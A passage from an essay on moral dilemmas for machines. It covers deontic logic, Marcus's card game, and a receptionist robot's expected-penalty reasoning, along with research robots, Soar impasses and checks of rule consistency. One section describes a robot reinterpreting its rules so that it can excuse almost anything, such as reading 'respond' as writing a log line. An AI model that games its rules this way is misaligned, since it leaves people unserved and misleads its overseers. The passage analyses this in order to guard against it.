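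Most of the debate has been about the first route, perhaps because Williams's essay was so influential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the second as the more serious threat and credits the philosopher David Brink with recognising its importance. Deontic consistency follows from two principles that are hard to reject: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an act is permissible exactly when the agent is not obliged to omit it. Someone who gives up agglomeration to block the first route still has to deal with the second.

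### When everything becomes obligatory

If a defender of dilemmas gives up only line 11 and accepts that carrying on is both obligatory and forbidden, agglomeration still yields O(A & B). Since doing both is impossible, inheritance then makes every act obligatory, which is the explosion that Kasenberg and Scheutz wanted their robot to avoid.

Ross wrote that for an act to be both required and forbidden "would be to put an end to all ethical judgment". McConnell complains that Ross never explained how. The explosion may explain it, since a robot that ought to do everything has no guidance. Anyone who defends genuine dilemmas therefore has to give up something else as well.

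Williams and Bas van Fraassen both rejected agglomeration. In "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973), van Fraassen proposed a test for obligation that explains how two oughts can fail to combine. An agent ought to do an act if some outcome that includes the act fulfils a set of demands that no outcome without the act fulfils. Carrying on fulfils the rule about conversations, and no outcome in which the robot breaks off does, so OA is true. OB is true for the same reason. No outcome includes both acts, so O(A & B) is false and there is no explosion.

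But giving up agglomeration also blocks harmless inferences. Suppose the robot ought to phone or message a visitor's host to say that the visitor has arrived, and ought not to phone because the host is in a meeting. It plainly ought to send a message. To derive this from the two oughts, we have to combine them and then work out what the combination requires, but without agglomeration we can't take the first step. If the robot still has the original demands, it can apply van Fraassen's test to them and get the right answer, because only an outcome with a message fulfils both. It can't do this if it has kept only a list of oughts.

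The logician E. J. Lemmon, writing in 1962, took dilemmas to be counterexamples to the principle that "ought" implies "can". There are other apparent counterexamples. If the robot promises to book a taxi by noon and then carelessly lets its battery run flat at eleven, it can't keep the promise, but it seems too lenient to say that it no longer ought to. The robot caused this problem itself, though, so the example doesn't show that an agent can have an impossible obligation through no fault of its own. Besides, the second route doesn't use the principle.

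*Inheritance.* Denying inheritance is a common reply to the second route, and the principle does have problems. The robot ought to call an ambulance for a colleague who has collapsed. It can do that only if a colleague has collapsed, so by inheritance it ought to be the case that a colleague has collapsed. (This is a version of the Good Samaritan paradox.) But the second route requires only the weaker principle that an agent that ought to do something ought to omit any act of its own that would prevent it. This principle avoids the paradox, because the collapse isn't an act of the robot's, and it still yields line 10.

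A subtler repair restricts inheritance to permissible acts. Standard deontic logic treats whatever is unavoidable as obligatory. The robot will unavoidably fail to do both A and B, so that failure is obligatory and doing both is impermissible. The obligation to do both therefore no longer implies an obligation to burn down the lobby. The robot can still make the inference about the host, since sending a message without phoning is permissible. But it still has an impossible obligation, and deontic consistency still fails. If responding is permissible, inheritance applies to it, so the robot ought not to carry on. If responding isn't permissible, it is forbidden. Either way, at least one of the robot's two obligatory acts is forbidden. The robot also has to establish that an act is permissible before it can infer anything from an obligation to do it.

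Paraconsistent logics change the meaning of "not" so that a statement and its negation can both be true without every other statement following from them. Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli proposed the first paraconsistent deontic logic in 1986. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's* (Vaz and Coniglio, 2025) gives a full account of what that logic's formulas mean and extends it to an infinite series of systems. In the paper's simplest models, either a statement or its negation is true, or both are. An act is obligatory if the statement that the agent does it is true in every acceptable world. A robot is therefore obliged both to carry on and not to carry on if "the robot carries on" and its negation are both true in every acceptable world.

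The original system has both a weak negation and a strong, classical one. It tolerates a conflict stated with the weak negation, such as when a student with a Friday class gets a ticket to see a favourite band that night. A conflict stated with the strong negation still makes everything obligatory, and Vaz and Coniglio put Sophie's dilemma in that group. They say that systems further up the series can represent her dilemma without making everything obligatory, but they leave to later work whether the distinction between weak and strong obligations matters in real situations.

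It is hard to see how the weak negation could apply in the lobby, since a security camera would show the robot either talking to the first visitor or not, never both. Vaz and Coniglio also acknowledge that if the "not" in "cannot do both" is classical, a paraconsistent logic can't solve the problem alone.

A defender of dilemmas can therefore avoid contradiction only by giving up a plausible principle. If the only reason for giving it up is that it rules out dilemmas, the argument is a standoff. The flat battery and ambulance cases provide independent reasons, but neither quite counts against the principle the defender has to reject, so the opponents seem to have the stronger case on the second route.

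### A card game with consistent rules

One can also object that the rules that produce a dilemma are inconsistent. Marcus counts rules as consistent if agents in some possible world could always obey all of them, and she illustrates this with a card game. Two players divide a shuffled pack equally, and each turns up one card per play, for 26 plays. The first rule is that black trumps red, and the second is that high trumps low. If one player turns up the ace of hearts (aces are high) and the other the two of spades, the first rule gives the trick to the two and the second gives it to the ace.

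The rules are still consistent by Marcus's definition, because the cards might fall so that the two rules never conflict. For example, if every red card met a black card of the same value, black would win all 26 tricks and the second rule would never apply.

A deal without conflicts is unlikely. Two cards conflict when their colours differ and the red card is higher. Whatever card the first player turns up, 26 of the other 51 cards are of the opposite colour. When the colours differ, the red card is higher in 78 of the 169 (13 × 13) equally likely combinations of values. The probability that a pair conflicts is therefore 26/51 × 78/169 = 12/51, or about 0.235, which gives an average of about six conflicts over the 26 plays in a deal.

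Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1980 paper "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" describes a card game in which two players split a shuffled deck and turn up their top cards together. Black cards beat red cards and high cards beat low ones, so the players get stuck whenever a red card meets a lower black card. This would happen about six times a game on average, but the rules are consistent because the cards could fall so that it never happens. Marcus argued that the same is true of moral codes, so an agent can face a dilemma even if its principles are consistent. She also thought that the reality of dilemmas gives people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer arise.

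Marcus's definition of consistency is easy to satisfy. In *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules*, Hamblin describes a car park where one sign tells drivers to leave their keys in the dash and another tells them to remove the ignition key. He calls a situation a quandary if anything a person does, including nothing, breaks a rule, so everyone who parks there faces one. But the signs are consistent by Marcus's definition, because there is a possible world in which nobody parks there and neither rule is broken. Stronger definitions would count them as inconsistent.

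Consistent principles can also give two agents obligations that cannot both be met. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, imagines that Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter a Cabbage Patch doll, and that the only shop in town has one left. Neither knows about the other. If an act is right when its foreseeable consequences are best, each ought to buy the doll, but only one can. McConnell doubts that the derivations above extend to such cases, because no single agent can choose the combined act of both buying it.

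Splitting the receptionist into two programs, one for each visitor, may not remove the conflict. Each program would have only one obligation, but they would share a voice, so a third program would have to decide which of them could use it. If the third program has to take both obligations into account, it has the same conflict the receptionist had.

### Regret without wrongdoing

McConnell and Earl Conee both objected to the argument from guilt on the ground that an agent can properly regret an act without having done wrong. In an example from Edmund Santurri, an army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield with too little anaesthetic. She saves his life and bitterly regrets the pain she caused, but rightly doesn't think she did wrong. Remorse, unlike regret, includes the belief that one has done wrong. If defenders of dilemmas say only that Sartre's student should feel regret,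 they haven't shown that he did wrong, and if they say he should feel remorse, they have assumed what they set out to prove.

Guilt can also be natural in people who have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who is driving carefully when a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under his car and dies. Although Bill was not at fault, it would be disturbing if he calmly said that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the boy's parents no apology.

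Appealing to what the agent owes, rather than what he feels, gives defenders a better argument, but it still doesn't establish that a dilemma is genuine. You may regret that your neighbour's house burned down without owing your neighbour anything, whereas the student owes something to his mother in particular. But Ross's broken promise also leaves a debt to a particular person, even though preventing the accident clearly overrode keeping the promise. A remainder of this sort is evidence that somebody had a claim, but it doesn't show whether another claim overrode it.

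Defenders also challenge their opponents to say what the agent in a supposed dilemma ought to do. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Isabella, a devout nun, can save her brother from execution only by sleeping with the man who condemned him. McConnell replies that opponents of dilemmas do not have to know what she should do. Historians may have evidence for two incompatible hypotheses and be unable to choose between them, but they still think there is a correct answer.

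This is a good reply in Isabella's case and in the student's, where one obligation may be stronger even if no one can tell which. It is less convincing for Sophie, because the example is set up so that her reasons for saving each child are equally strong, and there may be nothing left for her to find out.

Opponents such as Michael Zimmerman therefore hold that Sophie ought to save one child or the other. This disjunctive account seems natural in many cases. If two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can reach only one of them, few people would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. But neither stranger has a particular claim on the swimmer, whereas each child has one on Sophie. Sophie must also choose between acts that would each normally be forbidden, since she can save one child only by condemning the other. Some defenders of genuine dilemmas think the disjunctive account is much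 less plausible when every available act is forbidden.

Lisa Tessman developed this into a general view. She argues that some moral requirements are negotiable, because another good can make up for not meeting them, and that others are not. When two non-negotiable requirements conflict, a person will inevitably fail to meet one of them. Alan Donagan thought that moral rules hold absolutely but never conflict, because each contains unstated conditions that account for its apparent exceptions. The rule for Sophie might be "protect your child unless you can do so only by condemning another of your children". This removes the conflict in theory, but it has the odd implication that the rule never required her to protect the child she gives up.

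Whether Sophie did wrong depends on what "wrong" means. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* takes wrongdoing to involve condemnation, so that a person who has done wrong properly suffers guilt or deserves blame. It is hard to believe that Sophie did wrong in that sense, because no decent person would blame her for saving one of her children. A defender of genuine dilemmas can use "wrong" in a weaker sense, which means only that she failed to do something she ought to have done. But this makes the argument from guilt less convincing, since it is much less clear that someone who is not to blame should feel guilty.

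Philippa Foot, in "Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma" (1983), distinguished two uses of "ought". We can use it to state an obligation, and two such statements can both be true even when the obligations conflict. We can also use it to give a verdict on what it is best to do, and two incompatible verdicts cannot both be true. Defenders of dilemmas seem to need the second use too. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, for example, holds that a politician who must have a prisoner tortured to find a bomb faces a genuine dilemma, but he also thinks the politician should put the good of the community first, which is a verdict in favor of one of the two acts.

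If the all-things-considered ought is what an agent should do after taking every demand into account, Zimmerman's description of Sophie seems right. She ought to save one of her children, but it isn't true that she ought to save each. Defenders of genuine dilemmas are still right that nothing overrode her obligation to the child she lost, and a theory that mentions only her obligation to save one or the other leaves this out.

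### A debt that a machine can record

An overridden demand can leave a remainder even for a machine that feels nothing. When the receptionist robot breaks off to help the newcomer, it can record whom it left, what it still owed him, why it stopped and what would put things right. The record then works as a new demand. Once the robot is free, it apologises to the first visitor, gives him the rest of his answer and calls another taxi if he has missed his. If he has already gone, it passes the record to a member of staff. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner already decides at each step which norms to suspend, so it would need little more than a record of who lost out and what would make up for it.

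If the robot has no feelings, it has no guilt that could count as evidence of wrongdoing. Its apologies don't prove that it faced a genuine dilemma either. People can't turn guilt on and off to match their responsibility, as Bill's case shows. But designers could have the robot keep a more exact record of whether it was at fault and whether one demand overrode the other. It could then say "I'm sorry, somebody was hurt" when it had a good reason to leave and "I'm sorry, I forgot you" when it did not.

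One drawback of counting on the apology in advance is that the robot will break off more readily. Suppose that a good apology reduces the penalty for breaking off from 3 to 2. The robot should then break off when 1 + 19p is greater than 2, so the threshold for p falls from 2/19 to 1/19. If the apology reduced the penalty to 1, any chance of an emergency would justify breaking off. Designers who believe that an apology makes up for part of the loss can accept this. Those who agree with Tessman that nothing can make up for breaking certain requirements should keep the full penalty for those requirements and have the robot apologise anyway.

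The debts also compete with the robot's other tasks. If it attends to them only when nobody is waiting, a visitor it abandoned on a busy morning may never hear from it, so debts need a deadline or a set priority. The records would also help anyone following Marcus's advice. If the robot leaves thirty visitors mid-conversation every Friday afternoon, the company could add a second receptionist on Fridays.

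### Whether the receptionist faces one

The basic receptionist case is not a genuine dilemma, because one demand overrides the other and the robot is only uncertain about which. Even at the threshold, where the two acts have the same expected penalty, it is enough to say that the robot ought to do one or the other.

The robot should still help the collapsed colleague first, but the promise to the first visitor makes the case harder. He has let his taxi go, so the robot would inconvenience him more by leaving now, and it would owe him more if it did.

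The robot's situation is closer to Sophie's if two people will die without immediate help and it can reach only one. Neither person's claim overrides the other's, so the robot ought to help one of them but will leave its obligation to the other unmet. This is the closest the lobby example comes to a genuine dilemma, though the robot, unlike Sophie, doesn't have to condemn one person to save the other.

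McConnell does not count a predicament as a genuine dilemma if the agent got into it by doing something wrong, such as making two promises it knew would conflict. The robot did not cause its predicament this way, but its owners may have if they put it alone in a busy lobby and told it to respond to everyone who arrived.

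## Finding an action that was not on the list

Hiring a second receptionist would end the robot's conflict, but its owners can't do that while somebody is standing at the door. The robot can't obey both rules by carrying on or by breaking off, but it may have a new option. This is an action it hasn't yet considered that either meets both demands or is less bad than choosing between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, the American philosopher John Dewey saw practical intelligence as a creative, flexible way of finding out what works, even if that means rethinking one's ultimate aims. On this view, a good agent looks for a better action, or a better reading of its demands, before it decides which demand to give up.

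### One word away from the telephone

In *Open-World Dialog* (2009), Bohus and Horvitz describe a human receptionist they observed at Microsoft. She was on the phone arranging a conference room while a visitor filled in a registration form at her desk. Somebody came out of the building and caught her eye. People coming from that direction usually wanted a shuttle to another building, so she moved her mouth away from the phone and said softly, "Shuttle?" The newcomer gave a building number, and she ordered the shuttle on her computer without interrupting the call. When another person walked up, the newcomer told the receptionist with a gesture and a whisper that the shuttle was for two. She whispered the shuttle's number back, and returned to the visitor once he had finished the form.

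She succeeded partly by sequencing, or meeting the demands one after another. The form gave the visitor something to do by himself, so she could leave him without cutting their exchange short. Saying "Shuttle?" partly served the newcomer while taking almost nothing from the caller. It was also a request for information, because the newcomer would have corrected a wrong guess. She could also have called a colleague over, or read her duty to respond to people more specifically, as a duty to acknowledge them at once and help them in turn.

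Sequencing works if at least one demand can wait. If the first visitor needs ten more minutes and the newcomer needs one, helping the newcomer first makes someone wait one minute instead of ten. But a robot that always took the shortest job first could keep the first visitor waiting all afternoon if couriers with quick requests kept arriving.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the receptionist robot can turn to the newcomer and say, "One moment, is it urgent?" Asking carries a penalty of 1. If the answer is yes, the robot breaks off and incurs the usual penalty of 3. If the answer is no, it carries on, and the penalty for making a courier wait falls from 1 to 0.5 because he knows the robot has seen him. The expected penalty is 1 + 3p + 0.5(1 − p), or 1.5 + 2.5p.

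| Probability of an emergency (p) | Carry on | Break off | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 3 | 1.53 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 3 | 1.63 |
| 0.105 | 3.00 | 3 | 1.76 |
| 0.20 | 4.80 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 | 12.40 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 0.80 | 16.20 | 3 | 3.50 |

Asking is better than carrying on when p is above 1/33, or about 0.03, and better than breaking off when p is below 0.6. Its advantage is largest, about 1.24, at the old threshold of 2/19, where the robot's two original actions were equally good. Outside that range the robot shouldn't ask, because the question would waste the first visitor's time when emergencies are very rare, and the newcomer's time when an emergency is likely, such as when the newcomer is bleeding.

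Asking the question both reveals the urgency and helps preserve the courier's patience. If it only revealed the urgency, the total would be 2 + 2p, and asking would be best only when p is between about 0.06 and 0.5. A nod reassures the courier but reveals nothing, so it does little for her if her colleague has collapsed. With a penalty of 0.2 for the nod, the total is 0.7 + 19.5p, which is lower than the total for asking only when p is below about 0.05.

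The penalty for asking the question also depends on when it is asked. At a natural pause in the conversation, it might be only 0.2. Asking would then be better than carrying on at any value of p, and better than breaking off as long as p was below 0.92.

These comparisons all use the penalties, so a robot that looks for new options still has to weigh penalties unless it finds an option that fully meets both demands. The whispered "Shuttle?" came close to doing so, but the robot's question doesn't because it still interrupts somebody.

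### Who thought of "excuse me"?

Bohus and Horvitz also built a prototype called the Receptionist, an animated head on a screen that books shuttles and registers visitors. In a recorded demonstration, it is booking a shuttle for two people when a third walks in. The two start chatting while the booking goes through, so the Receptionist asks the newcomer, "Are you visiting someone?" It tells him it will help him in a moment, then turns back to the pair.

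The program tracks whether each person is in a conversation with it, what they are doing to start or end one, and whether they would respond if it spoke to them. The last of these lets it detect people who are waiting without trying to attract attention. It takes part in only one conversation at a time, but it remembers any that it has suspended. It decides when to suspend one using what Bohus and Horvitz call a "simple heuristic model", based on whether the moment is suitable and how long the newcomer has waited.

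Bohus and Horvitz, in *Models for Multiparty Engagement in Open-World Dialog*, report a test of this approach outside the laboratory. For 20 days, an avatar near an office kitchenette offered a trivia quiz to anyone who stopped. In 54 of its 121 engagements the person never played, and in another 50 nobody else was watching. The remaining 17 involved bystanders. When the avatar detected one, it told the player something like "Excuse me for one second" and invited the bystander to join in. If the player had reached the last question, it told the bystander that the game was nearly over and a new one could start soon.

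Bystanders replied to 20 of the avatar's 23 invitations. In two of the other three cases the player answered instead, and in the third the bystander left. Of the 15 games in which somebody turned up early enough to join, 8 gained a player. These 8 games are good examples of a new option, because the avatar turned two competing demands for attention into a single conversation with two people. But the camera sometimes lost or confused faces, and 4 of the 17 interactions broke down as a result.

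The replies show that people understood the invitation, but not that the avatar was right to interrupt. Nobody at the kitchenette had an emergency, and Bohus and Horvitz didn't compare the avatar with one that ignored bystanders. Still, the failures show why a machine that asks a question should have a sensible plan for getting no answer. If the receptionist robot's question in the lobby also got no answer 3 times in 23, and the robot then carried on as if nobody were there, its expected penalty would rise to about 1.57 + 4.65p, and asking would be best only up to p = 0.31. If the robot instead broke off whenever it got no answer, the total would be about 1.83 + 2.17p, and asking would remain best up to p = 0.54.

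Bohus and Horvitz wrote the avatar's policy by hand, including a different line to use after the player had made a mistake ("Perhaps you can use some help"). The avatar recognised the situation and produced the matching line, so any creativity belonged to its designers, as it did with the rules that Joyce's method selects in advance. Bohus and Horvitz hoped to replace the handwritten policy with one that calculates when a question is worth asking. The program would then decide when to say "excuse me", but its designers would still have supplied the idea of saying it.

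Luna, a more recent robot described in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (Cao, Moon and colleagues, 2025), composes most of its own sentences. Its designers first studied how people dealt with 246 interruptions in videos of discussions, talk shows and press briefings. Luna uses a language model to classify an interruption as agreement, help, a request for clarification or an attempt to take over. If someone asks for clarification, Luna answers and then resumes what it was saying. If someone tries to take over in the first five seconds of its turn, Luna says something like "Let me finish my thought", summarises the rest and gives way. The summary is a compromise between ignoring the person and stopping at once.

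In the experiment, 21 people discussed desert survival and capital punishment with Luna, which successfully handled 104 of 111 interruptions. Cao and colleagues estimate that a robot that ignored every interruption would have handled 30 of them, and that one that always gave way would have handled 94. Luna's more varied responses therefore handled ten more interruptions than always giving way would have. The difference may be smaller, because the estimate counts giving way to someone who is only agreeing as a failure, while the researchers scored it as a success both times Luna did it by mistake. Three participants said they wanted Luna to stop whenever they spoke.

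The study supports having a response between ignoring an interruption and yielding to it, but it doesn't test how to respond to a newcomer, because all the interruptions came from the person Luna was already talking to. Cao and colleagues leave groups to future work. Luna's wording was often new, but the kinds of response it chose from came from the people in the videos.

### When the rules select nothing

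Soar is a framework for building intelligent agents, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes it as one of the two oldest and most widely used of its kind. A Soar agent uses its knowledge to propose actions, called operators, and to set preferences among them. When those preferences don't determine which operator to choose, the agent reaches an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists four causes of an impasse: a tie, a conflict, a rejection and a missing choice. The receptionist's two rules would produce a tie, because they propose two operators without ranking them. If one rule ranked carrying on above responding and another ranked them the other way, the result would be a conflict.

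The Soar manual explains that when a program reaches an impasse, the architecture opens a subproblem, called a substate, to resolve it. The robot might predict the results of carrying on and of responding, then compare them. In the usual treatment of a tie, described in a Soar tutorial, the program evaluates each tied operator as a success, a failure or a number. If the robot rates carrying on as a failure because the newcomer is bleeding, it has the preference it lacked, so it returns to the original problem and responds.

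The architecture also stores the result. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* calls this process chunking and explains that it turns the work done in the subproblem into a new rule, so that the agent avoids the same impasse in similar situations. The robot would have to puzzle over a bleeding newcomer only once. But the stored rule is no better than the reasoning behind it. If the robot guessed that a quiet newcomer could wait, it may go on ignoring quiet newcomers.

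Soar's account of the "something" that the robot must add when its two rules select nothing is fairly ordinary. The robot starts a second piece of reasoning with a different goal and draws on knowledge it had not yet used. This is a good design, but when the robot evaluates the tied operators, it is only doing the weighing it had put off until needed, and it adds no options to the list. To find a new option, the robot would have to propose a third operator in the subproblem, which it could do only if it knew enough about its own abilities to construct one.

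Suppose the robot receptionist can, at any moment, look at either of two people, make one of 4 gestures and say one of 50 short phrases. That gives 400 combinations, which include raising a hand to the newcomer and asking, "One moment, is it urgent?" A computer can score all 400 almost instantly by deducing what each would do from what it knows about people and lobbies. But if the robot plans three acts ahead, there are 64 million sequences, so it needs some way to think of the promising ones first. The human receptionist could do this because she knew who usually came out of that door and what they wanted.

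If finding an action that its designers never thought of counts as creative, a perfectly logical machine can be creative, because every step of its search can follow from what it already knows. Some people would call a machine creative only if it changed what it was searching for, as Dewey's practical reasoner may do. The robot receptionist doesn't need to do that, since asking about urgency serves the aims it already had. The conflict doesn't force the robot to be creative in either sense. It could toss a coin instead, which would usually be worse but wouldn't be illogical.

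Sometimes no better action exists. If two people will die without immediate help and the robot can reach only one, adding actions to the list mostly adds ways to help neither. Sophie's third option, refusing to choose, was worse than either of the others. Searching also takes time. If the penalty for an unanswered emergency grows by 1 every ten seconds, a minute of searching adds 6, twice the penalty for breaking off. The robot should stop searching after a second or two and take the best option it has.

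### Making a rule more specific

The philosopher Henry Richardson took a different approach in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), proposing that we can resolve some conflicts by making one of the norms more specific. "Respond to anyone who arrives" doesn't specify how or how soon. The robot's designers might change it to "acknowledge anyone who arrives within ten seconds, and help them as soon as you are free or their need becomes urgent". If the newcomer is a courier, the robot can satisfy the first part with a glance and a raised hand, then continue its conversation.

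Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, would have asked what justifies the new wording. He thought a conflict between two principles could be rationally resolved only by a third that was more general and better supported than either. Richardson's reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought we may revise general principles in light of particular judgements and vice versa. We keep adjusting both until they support one another, and the competing considerations end up "not so much compared as transformed".

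Reinterpretation can also make a rule more abstract. The robot's two rules probably exist for much the same reason, to keep people in the lobby from feeling ignored. If both rules are restated as that purpose, the robot can serve it by raising a hand, but would serve it rather badly by giving one visitor an hour of undivided attention.

An agent that may reinterpret its rules during a conflict can excuse almost anything. The robot could decide that "do not break off a conversation" means "do not break off a conversation without saying when you will be back", and then leave any conversation it likes. One useful test is whether everyone who obeys the new rule also obeys the old one. Acknowledging a newcomer within ten seconds and then helping him passes, because it is one way of responding. Announcing a return time and leaving fails, because the robot has still broken off the conversation.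 The new rule is therefore an exception, perhaps a reasonable one, and the robot should still apologise to the visitor it left.

The test isn't enough by itself. If "respond" can mean "record the arrival in a log", a robot that writes one line and otherwise ignores the newcomer has obeyed both versions of its rule. That reading is flawed, since it does nothing for the newcomer. It also removes the debt, because a robot that believes it has responded has no reason to apologise. A sensible precaution is to let the robot act on its new reading but record its debts under the old wording, so that people can see what it has excused itself from.

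Even carefully written tests will leave some need for judgement. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, holds that there is "no escape" from judgement when principles conflict, but that a judgement isn't arbitrary if the agent stays within what the principles demand. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, describes Richardson's method as a way to keep the foundations of an ethical theory firmly connected to its applications. The ten-second rule seems to keep that connection, which the log entry breaks, but a newcomer who got a wave and then waited forty minutes might disagree.

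### Calling a person, or doing nothing

A machine can also leave the decision to somebody else. An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why an agent might do this. Ann has to make an important investment decision when she is tired after a long and stressful day. Her tiredness has no bearing on which investment is better, but it gives her a reason not to act on her own assessment, which Raz called an exclusionary reason. Designers could similarly treat a conflict between a machine's demands as a sign that its verdict is less reliable than usual and that a person should decide.

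Whether paging someone is worthwhile depends on how quickly they can come. Suppose a manager takes two minutes to reach the lobby, and the delay carries a penalty of 8 if the newcomer has an emergency and 0.5 if the newcomer is a courier. If paging her adds 0.5 and p is the probability of an emergency, the expected penalty is 0.5 + 8p + 0.5(1 − p), or 1 + 7.5p. That is better than asking the newcomer when p is below 0.1. If the manager is busy and paging her adds 1, the expected penalty is 1.5 + 7.5p, and asking is better if there is any chance of an emergency. The manager may also be talking to somebody when the page arrives, in which case she faces the same kind of conflict as the robot.

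Under a stricter policy, a machine would judge each act by its lowest score on any demand, as in the rule that picked the (4, 4) compromise, but would do nothing if every act fell below a set minimum. This is sometimes sensible. A machine with conflicting demands about deleting a customer's files, for example, should probably leave them alone and ask. But with a minimum of 5, the machine would reject even the (4, 4) compromise and do nothing.

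In the lobby, doing nothing is a bad choice because a silent robot incurs both penalties. With a one-in-ten chance of an emergency, they come to 5.9, compared with 1.75 for asking. It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing, since carrying on with the conversation could be described as doing nothing new. Leaving the files alone is a good default because they will still be there tomorrow, but the person at the door may not be able to wait. Designers who want a conflicted machine to hold back therefore have to decide what it should do while it waits for help. The receptionist might page the manager and ask the newcomer what has happened.

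## Whether consistent rules can prevent conflicts

Nobody would have to work out what a machine should do in a conflict if its designers could remove every conflict before they switched it on. It is tempting to think that consistent rules would be enough. But "consistent" can mean at least three things:

- A set of rules is *contradiction-free* if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from it.
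- It is *sometimes obeyable* if there is some situation in which the agent can obey all the rules.
- It is *always obeyable* if the agent can obey all the rules in every situation it can reach.

A set of rules prevents conflicts only if all the rules can be obeyed together in every situation. The receptionist robot's two rules, like the rules of Marcus's card game, don't contradict each other and can be obeyed together in some situations. But the robot can't always obey both, because a second visitor can walk in.

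The robot's owners could prevent this conflict without changing the rules by installing a turnstile that stays locked while the robot is talking. No newcomer could then reach the desk mid-conversation, so the robot could always obey both rules.

The situations an agent can reach also depend on what it has already done. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that helps people dress. One rule requires it to open the curtain within 40 minutes of calling for support. Another, an odd rule used only for illustration, forbids it to open the curtain for 30 minutes after a dressed user asks it to. If the request comes ten minutes after the call, the robot must keep the curtain closed for all 30 minutes it has left to open it. If the request had come five minutes after the call, the robot could have opened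 the curtain in the last five minutes before its deadline. If it had opened the curtain as soon as it called for support, it would already have obeyed the first rule, and the request would have caused no conflict.

Feng and colleagues call this a situational conflict, because it arises only in some of the situations that trigger the rule. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes those situations as dead ends. A vacuous conflict is worse, because triggering the rule always leads to some rule being broken. "Open the curtain within 30 minutes of a request" and "do not open it within 40 minutes of a request" conflict in this way. A machine can still obey both rules if it never receives a request.

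### The cost of checking

Suppose the robot receptionist has 40 rules. They form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), so a person who spends a minute on each pair needs 13 hours to check them all. Checking the 9,880 combinations of three at the same rate would take about 165 hours, and it would still be necessary, because three rules can conflict even when no two of them do. For example, three rules might require the robot to unlock the doors, phone the fire brigade and send the visitors out, all within two minutes of a fire alarm. If each task takes one minute, the robot can do any two of them in time but not all three.

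A computer does not need to check every combination of rules, because a course of action that obeys all 40 rules in a situation also obeys every pair and every three. When the rules are propositional, meaning they are built from yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not", looking for such a course of action is a satisfiability problem. The computer must make each statement true or false so that all the rules hold. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, though programs often solve very large cases.

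That is the work needed to check one situation. If 40 yes-or-no facts about the lobby matter, there are 2⁴⁰ situations, or about 1.1 trillion. A program that checked a million of them a second would take about 13 days, and with 60 facts it would take more than 36,000 years. Better programs rule out huge numbers of situations at once, but no known method can always do so.

Many of these situations will never occur, and the designers have to know which. Determining whether a series of events can lead from an empty lobby to a particular conflict is a planning problem. Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that planning with yes-or-no facts is in general PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than satisfiability. One reason is that the shortest route to a conflict may be extremely long. For example, forty switches that work like the digits of a binary counter go through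 about 1.1 trillion settings before reaching the last one.

Rules such as "acknowledge every visitor whom nobody else has acknowledged" need first-order logic, in which a statement can cover everything of some kind, however many there are. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved a result that implies no program can always determine whether a given set of first-order statements is free of contradictions. A program can search through the possible proofs and will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but if there isn't, it may search forever.

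This rules out a method that works for every set of rules, but designers need an answer for only one set. If the lobby never holds more than 50 people, they can replace a rule about every visitor with 50 propositional rules, and a rule about every pair of visitors with 1,225. Feng and colleagues translated their rules into a form of first-order logic and used a program to check them for faults. In nine case studies, teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers used the program on 233 rules, which contained 62 problems. The program also checks for problems that are not conflicts, such as a rule that repeats what others already require.

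### Checking small models

Engineers who use formal verification try to prove that a design meets its specification. In model checking, a common method, a program examines every possible run of a simplified model of the design. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied formal verification to an agent that ranks its plans by how unethical they are in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). Dennis and Fisher describe one of the tests in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). An uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and its policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, to itself and to property. It might be able to land in a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty field or on an empty public road. The researchers checked its choice for any combination of available plans and confirmed, for example, that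 it would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

The aircraft still can't always obey its rules. If it can choose only between the road and the field with people in it, either choice risks breaking a rule. The researchers proved that it breaks the less serious one, so they verified how the aircraft settles conflicts. They proved this only "to the best of its beliefs", so an aircraft that mistakes a crowded field for an empty one can behave exactly as verified and still land on somebody.

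Dennis and Fisher also describe model checking a robot that used Asimov's laws to choose between two or three tasks when a person was walking towards danger. Under each law, either task in a pair can be better or the two can be equal, so three laws give up to 27 combinations for two tasks and 19,683 for three. The model checker confirmed, for instance, that whenever the robot chose a task that violated the third law, every other task violated the first or the second. A fourth task would raise the number of combinations to as many as 387 million.

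More recent work checks the rules before anyone builds the machine. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a home-care robot. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the user does not agree to the call, it must not make one for four minutes. Each rule looks sound, but they conflict if the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot then has to call by the third minute but may not call until after the fourth.

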